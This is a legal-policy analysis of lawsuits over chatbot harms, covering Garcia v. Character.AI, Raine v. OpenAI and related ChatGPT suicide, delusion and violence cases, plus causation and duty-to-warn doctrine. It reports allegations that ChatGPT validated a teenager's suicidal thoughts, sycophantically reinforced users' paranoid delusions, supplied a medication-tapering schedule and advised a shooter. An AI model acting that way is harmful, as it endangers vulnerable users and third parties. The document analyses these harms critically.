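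The terms are not public, so it is unclear how much the defendants paid or whether they promised any changes to the app. About a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center announced in a joint statement that they would keep working together on young people's safety. Garcia could not ask a judge to enforce that statement because it is not a court order.

Much of the evidence also remained private. Garcia told senators in September 2025 that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but that she was not allowed to, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

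### What the company changed

The app's age rating changed in August 2024, two months before Garcia filed her suit. Cheddar reported that the company announced protections for children and suicide-prevention resources on the day she filed. The company almost certainly began designing these earlier, though it may have known that a suit or news coverage was coming.

In December 2024, days after families in Texas filed another suit, the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. The biggest change came in October 2025, when the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. The ban went further than the age checks and filters that Garcia had criticized the company for lacking.

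The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but nobody has shown that they caused it. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California had just passed a law on them, and senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the announcement. Garcia's suit and testimony had helped create that pressure, so their effect is hard to isolate. The company announced the ban ten weeks before the settlement, so the settlement cannot have imposed it.

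### Whether a settlement wastes the case

Skeptics of impact litigation can object that the defendants in *Garcia* settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeals court could decide whether it was a product. Other families can't use the sealed evidence, and a company as rich as Google can treat settlements as a cost of business. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that companies facing many similar suits have good reason to settle those likely to produce unfavourable rules and fight the ones they expect to win, which over time makes the case law more favourable to them.

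Tech Justice Law Project sees the ruling itself as the achievement. Its *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), written before the settlement, called the ruling "truly historic" and a clear signal to AI companies. The settlement did not erase the ruling, and lawyers can still cite it. Goldman, who thinks Conway was wrong, predicted that her ruling would encourage more suits. Rinkerman counts seven filed against OpenAI in California state courts in 2025, and Garcia's lawyers brought them.

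Tech Justice Law is right that *Garcia* made it easier for later plaintiffs to get past a motion to dismiss, but those plaintiffs still have no precedent on whether a chatbot's design caused a death or what a company must do to make a chatbot safe. Garcia's lawyers could not have insisted on a trial to get one, because the rules of the legal profession left the decision to settle to her, even if continuing the case might have helped others.

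## Raine v. OpenAI and the ChatGPT suicide and delusion cases

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, and it applied the argument made against a companion app in *Garcia* to a frontier developer's main product.

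The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him practical help. They say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's own mentions, but the company never stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI already automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material. That allegation could help them considerably, because a jury judging a product's design considers whether a safer one was feasible.

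Tech Justice Law, which had represented Megan Garcia, began preparing the case in the summer of 2025 and then brought in the law firm Edelson PC. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the design of technology products, advised the lawyers on technical questions and ran much of the publicity, according to its *Litigation Case Study*. Tech Justice Law has since left the case but has brought many of the suits that followed.

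### The wave of suits

On November 6, 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California. Four were over the suicides of ChatGPT users: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks brought the other three, saying that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. All seven people first used ChatGPT for ordinary things such as schoolwork, recipes or spiritual guidance, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). The four suits over deaths also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against encouraging suicide.

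The lawyers then asked the state courts to coordinate the cases by assigning them all to one judge for shared motions and discovery. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did a bank suing for the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which paused all 12 listed cases until a coordinating judge took over. Coordination lets the families share the expense of the depositions they need, which no single family could easily pay for. But it also took away the lead the Raines had as the first to sue.

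Later suits cover a wider range of harm. In June 2026 a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, and in July a man with bipolar disorder sued after surviving an attempt. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication, in effect practising medicine without a licence. Tech Justice Law also represents Leila Turner-Scott, whose 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, died of an overdose in 2025 after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs.

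The best count comes from a hearing on July 24, 2026, when OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, a defendant in some of the cases, faced about two dozen suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law filed four more suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Those four and the epilepsy case bring the total to roughly 30.

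The coordinated cases have moved slowly. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees them, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By early December 2026, none of the cases appeared to have a trial date, a settlement or a ruling on whether the claims are valid. A related case over a killing is proceeding separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April to pause it.

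### What the families say went wrong inside OpenAI

The families' central allegations concern decisions OpenAI's managers made before any of these people used ChatGPT. The first eight suits all concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024, the day before Google was due to present its rival, Gemini.

The families allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to meet that date. The allegation rests on a July 2024 Washington Post report, in which a member of OpenAI's preparedness team conceded that the process had been "squeezed". OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners. The preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The families' evidence of rushed testing is therefore largely about testing for catastrophic risks, although their lawsuits concern suicides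 and delusions.

This is also a weakness in the families' case, because OpenAI could have spent a month carefully testing GPT-4o for weapons knowledge and still learned nothing about how it would treat a depressed teenager. The families need to show that the tests OpenAI skipped, or never designed, would have revealed the danger. Their best evidence may be a post OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued, in which it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If OpenAI mainly tested single questions and answers, it would have missed the kind of conversation Adam Raine had for months.

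The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to add a second allegation. They say that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that just before GPT-4o's release OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation, let users feel heard and direct them to help. They also say that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and instead instructed the model to take care in risky situations. The Raines now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct as well as carelessness, which would make punitive damages easier to win.

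The change can reasonably be defended, because crisis counsellors are trained to keep a distressed person talking and a flat refusal could leave someone feeling more alone. The Raines answer that a counsellor who keeps talking also gets help when the danger grows, which OpenAI's system did not do. Whatever OpenAI wrote when it changed the rule would settle the point. The Raines' theory looks much weaker if clinicians recommended the change than if the product team wanted longer conversations.

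Third, the families allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people using it. They cite a memory that stored intimate details, human-sounding empathy, constant follow-up questions and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user says. They also allege that people inside the company had warned that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew one update to the model in late April 2025 because it flattered users too much, but that update came out about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it cannot explain his death.

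Unlike Hunt, these plaintiffs have an injury to sue over, so they can ask who chose the launch date, who objected and what the safety staff had not finished. The same people and deadlines determine how thoroughly a company tests for catastrophic risks. If a jury decided that OpenAI was careless to set its testing schedule around a competitor's event, every developer's lawyers would have to take that into account at the next launch.

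The effect might be much narrower, though. *For All Issues So Triable*, in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that tort law is useful because it deals with harm that has happened and ignores speculation. It observes that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's main AI safety bills mentioned sycophancy, and that researchers had better ways to measure bioweapon risk than to judge how a chatbot treats a troubled teenager. On that view, OpenAI's sensible response to losing would be to test more for self-harm, which it could do without any additional work on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

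### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but saying that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to the company, the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also said that he was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

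An existing illness is not a complete defence. A defendant has to take an injured person as it finds him, so making a vulnerable boy's condition worse can still be a tort. But the illness gives the jury another explanation for the death and can reduce the damages. This may be why Tech Justice Law now emphasizes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), he had no history of mental illness, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. OpenAI's best argument against the Raines therefore doesn't apply to Habib's case, though the absence of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

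In its filing, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT. Its terms forbid people under 18 to use the service without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". The terms are unlikely to defeat the case by themselves, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI had a system for detecting conversations about self-harm, so it foresaw them. The jury could still assign part of the blame to Adam, which would reduce what his parents receive.

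A greater threat to the families' cases is the defence that suicide is a person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. American courts long treated suicide that way, but California's courts make exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court said that a defendant who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable if the victim then takes his own life. If the defendant was merely negligent, the plaintiff generally has to show that the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to suicide. The Raines therefore have another reason to allege intent.

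OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him, and the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. The families can answer that they are suing over the design of something OpenAI sells to hundreds of millions of people, and that OpenAI, unlike a pastor, has a monitoring system that counts warning signs. OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT is a service and therefore outside product liability law, a question the *Garcia* court left open.

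### Proving causation

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether something can cause this kind of harm in people, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in the plaintiff. In a drug case, the plaintiff normally needs scientific experts for both.

Federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert by applying *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. They ask whether the expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. California's courts, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, a small dental implant company claimed that a university's botched clinical trial had cost it up to $1 billion in profits. The state's Supreme Court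 upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the company's expert because his reasoning was speculative and his data did not support it. Under *Sargon*, judges do not choose between competing experts, but they do check that each expert's conclusion follows from the evidence.

When *Daubert* went back to the Ninth Circuit, the court required proof that the drug at least doubled the risk. If people exposed to something suffer a harm at *R* times the rate of otherwise similar people, the share of harm among the exposed that would not have happened without the exposure is (*R* − 1)/*R*. If *R* is 1.2, the exposure accounts for one case in six. Only if *R* is above 2 does it account for more than half, which makes it more likely than not that any particular victim's harm came from the exposure.

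Nobody has published a value of *R* for ChatGPT and suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have felt better after talking to it.

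Researchers have instead tested how chatbots respond. In a RAND study that appeared on the day the Raines sued, Ryan McBain and colleagues had clinicians rank 30 questions about suicide by risk, then put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question in the highest risk category. Their responses to intermediate-risk questions were inconsistent, and McBain told Fortune (2025) that "we need some guardrails". OpenAI could cite the result on the highest-risk questions in its defence. The study also asked each question in isolation, so it could not detect safeguards weakening over weeks of conversation.

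Au Yeung and colleagues tested a situation closer to the facts of the delusion cases in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). They wrote 16 scripts in which a simulated user gradually becomes delusional over 12 messages, and ran them on eight models. In about 40% of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help or tried to steer the user to safety. Models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. This is useful evidence of a defect, but because the users were simulated, the study could not show that anyone became ill.

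Two studies did examine people. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their condition, most often by reinforcing delusions (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, 2026). They could have missed many cases because doctors rarely asked about chatbots, and without a comparison group they could not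 calculate a risk.

This evidence makes it plausible that a chatbot can worsen delusions in vulnerable people. It is much weaker on suicide, and far weaker overall than EDF's evidence on eggshells. Robert Heath could feed DDE to ducks, but researchers cannot ethically assign depressed teenagers to a flattering chatbot to test whether it harms them. Researchers can also still weigh eggshells from 1947, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outsiders cannot recreate the version Adam Raine used.

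OpenAI could probably produce a better study than anyone else, because it has the conversations and knows exactly when it changed the model. If messages about suicide or delusions rose among existing users right after an update and fell after OpenAI withdrew it, it would be hard to attribute that pattern to illnesses the users already had.

To prove specific causation, the families can use a transcript of the alleged cause at work, which plaintiffs in drug cases never have. An expert can point to the message after which a user stopped mentioning his friends. The transcript also helps OpenAI, which can point to each time the chatbot told him to call someone. Causation should be easier to prove in the epilepsy case, because doctors already know that reducing seizure medication can kill, so the question is mainly whether the woman followed ChatGPT's schedule. But the alleged defect in that case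 is bad information, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product, as in the mushroom pickers' case.

### The social-media trials as a test

No jury has yet heard this kind of evidence about a chatbot. The closest comparison is Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube, in which she won a $6 million verdict in March 2026. That case also involved a young user, an allegedly addictive design and a mental illness with several possible causes.

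Kaley's case survived because of a 2023 ruling in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims because she did not think social media platforms were products in the usual sense. But she let the plaintiffs sue for negligence, and found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims about the platforms' design. Kaley therefore won without establishing that Instagram is a product. The families suing OpenAI could win the same way if Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service.

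Kuhl later let the jury hear most of the plaintiffs' scientific experts, including the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke, who testified about addiction. Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a painful family life and that her therapists had not treated her for social media addiction. OpenAI makes essentially the same argument about Adam Raine. But California law requires only that the defendant's conduct be a "substantial factor" in the harm, so the jurors could believe much of what Meta said about Kaley's family and still hold the company liable.

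The verdict suggests that a California jury will accept causation in a mental health case without a study showing that the risk doubled. But the families have a harder case to make than Kaley did. Her lawyers could rely on more than ten years of research on social media, including experiments, while research on chatbots has hardly begun. In the best known experiment, economists paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks and found that their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Kaley was also alive to testify, and her lawyers did not have to overcome the old rule about suicide.

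A New Mexico jury found against Meta in the same month, but that case is less informative about causation because the state sued under its consumer protection law and did not have to prove what had made any one child ill. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes thousands of further claims pending in federal court. The Lanier Law Firm is involved in both waves of litigation, having tried Kaley's case and now representing Zane Shamblin's parents.

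### What the families want besides money

The Raines want the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, end conversations when users discuss methods of self-harm, and alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They also want refusals that users cannot get around, warnings about psychological dependency, limits on marketing to minors, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Hyperdimensional says the request "amounts to public policy". Amaurie Lacey's father also wants an injunction, according to Tech Justice Law's page about his case.

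These requests rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and a subscription fee might satisfy its requirement of lost money or property. Under that law, a plaintiff can seek an order that protects the general public, as California's Supreme Court confirmed in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017). This helps the Raines because no order can protect Adam, and a federal court would ask what danger they themselves still face.

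Tech Justice Law, which published the report *Designing Technology Remedies* in May 2026, clearly regards court orders as a main purpose of its suits. The audit is the most interesting item on the Raines' list for catastrophic risk. A monitor who reported to a judge would be more independent than an auditor the company hires and can replace. But the monitor would check only whether OpenAI was obeying this order, which would cover age checks, warnings and conversations about self-harm. To extend oversight to how OpenAI tests and releases its models, the families would have to ask for something like a minimum testing period before a launch. They have alleged facts that might justify such a request, but the Raines' list does not include one.

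OpenAI has already done part of what the Raines asked for. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behavior and applying stricter rules to those who seem under 18. These measures are weaker than the proposed order, because parents have to opt in to the controls and the age estimate can be wrong. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing what OpenAI tells parents about the controls. OpenAI does not appear to have accepted the kind of monitor the Raines want.

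The suit very probably sped up these changes. OpenAI promised better safeguards on the day of the filing, and Altman announced the plan to estimate ages on September 16, the day Matthew Raine testified to the Senate. But regulators were also pressing the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, wrote to it that month about Adam's death, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies. Adam's story featured in all of these events, so the suit may have influenced OpenAI more by prompting officials to act than by threatening damages.

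### What discovery has made public

Discovery has produced almost nothing so far. The families' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require terabytes of records and depositions of at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The February order then stopped them from asking a judge to force OpenAI to hand anything over until the coordinating judge took charge. Most of the complaints' information about the inside of the company comes from journalists, former employees and OpenAI's own publications. The families found the conversations on the users' devices and accounts. OpenAI filed its excerpts from Adam's chats under seal.

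Courts have been quicker to order disclosure in other cases against OpenAI. In Jane Doe's stalking case, filed in April 2026, Judge Kahn gave OpenAI about a week to hand her lawyers her alleged stalker's chat logs, Bloomberg Government reported. In the copyright suits by the New York Times and others, a federal judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to produce 20 million anonymized conversations, according to Edelson PC (2026). Researchers would learn a great deal about dependence and delusion from those conversations, but the plaintiffs may use them only to look for copied articles.

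Discovery also applies to plaintiffs, so families considering a suit can expect requests for private material. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of those who attended Adam's memorial service, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. OpenAI could argue that it needed to find witnesses to Adam's state of mind, which is relevant because his parents claim that ChatGPT caused his death.

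The families may eventually obtain internal company research, as the plaintiffs suing Meta did. Court filings unsealed in November 2025, about three years into that litigation, described an internal study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta had ended the project and said its method was flawed. In a suit filed in July 2026, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal research. If such research exists, it would help the plaintiffs' experts more than any outside study.

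The families can get documents about catastrophic risk in discovery only if the judge considers them relevant. He would probably refuse a request for everything OpenAI knows about biological weapons. But the families have alleged that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests, so they have a good argument for seeing the test plan, the results, the objections and the approval to launch. Many of those documents would come from the preparedness team. As in *Garcia*, though, a settlement could permanently keep them from the public.

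## Suits over violence by chatbot users against other people

The suicide and delusion cases mostly concern harm to chatbot users. Other suits concern people whom a user attacked. The victims of a biological or cyber attack planned with an AI model would probably be non-users too, so these suits are the closest existing test of what such victims could win from a developer.

### The attacks and the suits

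On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had a history of mental illness and had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft for wrongful death that December, alleging that the chatbot had deepened his paranoia over several months and agreed that his mother was a threat. Edelson PC (2026), which brought the case, describes it as the first wrongful death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The case is pending in state court in San Francisco.

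Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to the estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and asked the court to defer to the Adams case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Hagens Berman lists the ruling as a defeated motion to dismiss, but Seeborg decided only that the federal case could go ahead. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed anything to Soelberg or his mother.

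In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in federal court in California in March 2026, Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini drew his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Jonathan hurt nobody else, but he died by suicide on October 2, 2025. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. No court appears to have ruled on the claims. Because Jonathan was the only person who died, the court can decide the case without ruling on what duty Google has to people other than its users.

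A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on where and when he would find the most victims (Fortune, 2026). Ikner has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* against OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Florida. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. A survivor sued OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

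OpenAI told the press that ChatGPT had given Ikner factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence. In court it argued that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not appear to have ruled on those arguments.

The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that a specialized safety team concluded she was a credible threat to real people and urged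 managers to tell the Canadian police, but that the managers overruled it. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not learn of until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Victims and their families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco in April, alleging negligence, wrongful death, product liability, aiding and abetting, and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. The provincial government has since sued as well.

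Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. In September the company asked the court to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts could hear them. It argued in its motions that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

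A lot of money depends on that motion. Canada's Supreme Court has capped compensation for pain and suffering since 1978, at an amount now below C$500,000, and British Columbia's wrongful death statute pays parents nothing for grief. OpenAI can cite *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let American manufacturers send a suit over a Scottish plane crash to Scotland, even though Scottish law was worse for the families. But British Columbia is now suing OpenAI, which makes it awkward for the company to invoke the province's interests.

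### When a company must protect strangers

American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. A bus passenger who overhears a murder plot and tells nobody is not liable to the victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court explained that a duty can arise from a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. A defendant who helped create the danger also owes the ordinary duty of reasonable care.

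The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must show a special relationship to support their claim that OpenAI should have called the police. Their best precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and the student killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

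Courts and legislators soon narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn because the offender had not threatened an identifiable child. A 1985 California statute limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A Florida appeals court rejected *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), so Joshi cannot safely rely on *Tarasoff*.

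OpenAI can argue that it is much less like the psychologist in Tarasoff than the plaintiffs suggest, because it has hundreds of millions of users, does not diagnose them and usually cannot be sure who they are. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI employed people to judge whether users were dangerous, and that those people allegedly judged this user. The claim could then depend on whether she had threatened identifiable people, which the chat logs should help to establish.

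The plaintiffs have an easier case if ChatGPT itself made an attack more likely. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to win it forced another motorist off the road, killing him. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station had created the danger, and it rejected a free-speech defence. The victim did not have to be a listener for the station to be liable. The same court had held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that product liability law also protects bystanders, reasoning that they cannot inspect a car or choose a safer one.

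This route suits the Adams estate best. The estate does not need to prove that OpenAI should have warned Adams, because it alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's belief that she was his enemy. Joshi's case is harder if ChatGPT mainly answered questions. Law360 reported that she argues the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gives her some support. In that case, a federal appeals court let the families of a contract killer's victims sue the publisher of a murder manual he had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI would not make a similar concession.

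### The criminal's own decision

A defendant can also argue that the attacker's decision to commit a crime breaks the chain of causation. The argument fails if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability by blaming the stranger for attacking the guest.

The difficult question is how specifically OpenAI must have foreseen the violence. It surely knows that some of its users will commit murder, but a phone company knows the same about its customers. Joshi's complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that Ikner's questions "cumulatively" gave reason to think he was planning violence, possibly at his own university. An innocent student might well ask when the student union is busiest, but the question means something different after a series of questions about guns. A system that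 judged each message separately could miss that difference.

Even if the jury finds OpenAI liable, it can assign most of the fault to the killer. Under a rule California voters adopted in 1986, a negligent defendant pays for pain and grief only in proportion to its share of the fault.

### What a warning inside the company proves

The June 2025 flag is the most valuable allegation in any of these suits because it lets the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that OpenAI noticed one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users, and that its own experts recommended what the plaintiffs say it should have done. Otherwise, they would have to argue that OpenAI should have noticed her. If managers overruled the experts to protect the company's image, a jury could also award punitive damages.

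The flag is weaker support for the aiding and abetting claim, because OpenAI closed the account it knew about. The plaintiffs would have to show either that OpenAI knew about the second account, which it denies, or that its earlier help mattered.

The plaintiffs must also show that a call to the police would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. Police might have searched the house or arranged treatment, or they might have interviewed the shooter and left, as the campus police did with Tarasoff's killer. OpenAI's list of the local institutions involved suggests it will blame some of them. The plaintiffs could argue instead that OpenAI should have kept her from opening another account, which was within its power. They would still need to show that losing ChatGPT would have stopped her.

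Jane Doe alleges in her stalking case that OpenAI's system flagged her ex-boyfriend for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. The reviewer may have been careless, or the system may raise so many false alarms that reviewers stop believing it. The plaintiffs need discovery to find out which, including on how many accounts OpenAI flagged in the same month and what happened to them.

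On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs be made public on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She let the parties withhold advice about making weapons. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The logs can show whether ChatGPT encouraged her, but they don't include what OpenAI's managers said to one another about the police.

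### If a model helped with a biological or cyber attack

Suppose someone uses a frontier model to prepare a biological attack that kills thousands of people, or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and victims' families sue the developer for negligence.

Foreseeability would be easier to prove than in the shooting cases. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company that made the fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It reasoned partly that so few people could build such a bomb that the company had no reason to expect one. A frontier developer could hardly make that argument if it had tested whether its model would let more people carry out an attack.

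Several developers have already published such assessments. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent two months later. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires should add to that evidence, because the statute covers only "foreseeable" catastrophic risks. A judge might still say nobody could have foreseen the particular attack, but in 2003 a federal judge in New York let families of people killed on September 11 sue the airlines and Boeing, although nobody had carried out an attack quite like it before.

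The developer could also use the assessments as proof of reasonable care if it had found a danger, added strong safeguards and had outsiders test them. The families' case would be strongest if the assessments showed that the developer knew of a weakness and left it in place to meet a launch date.

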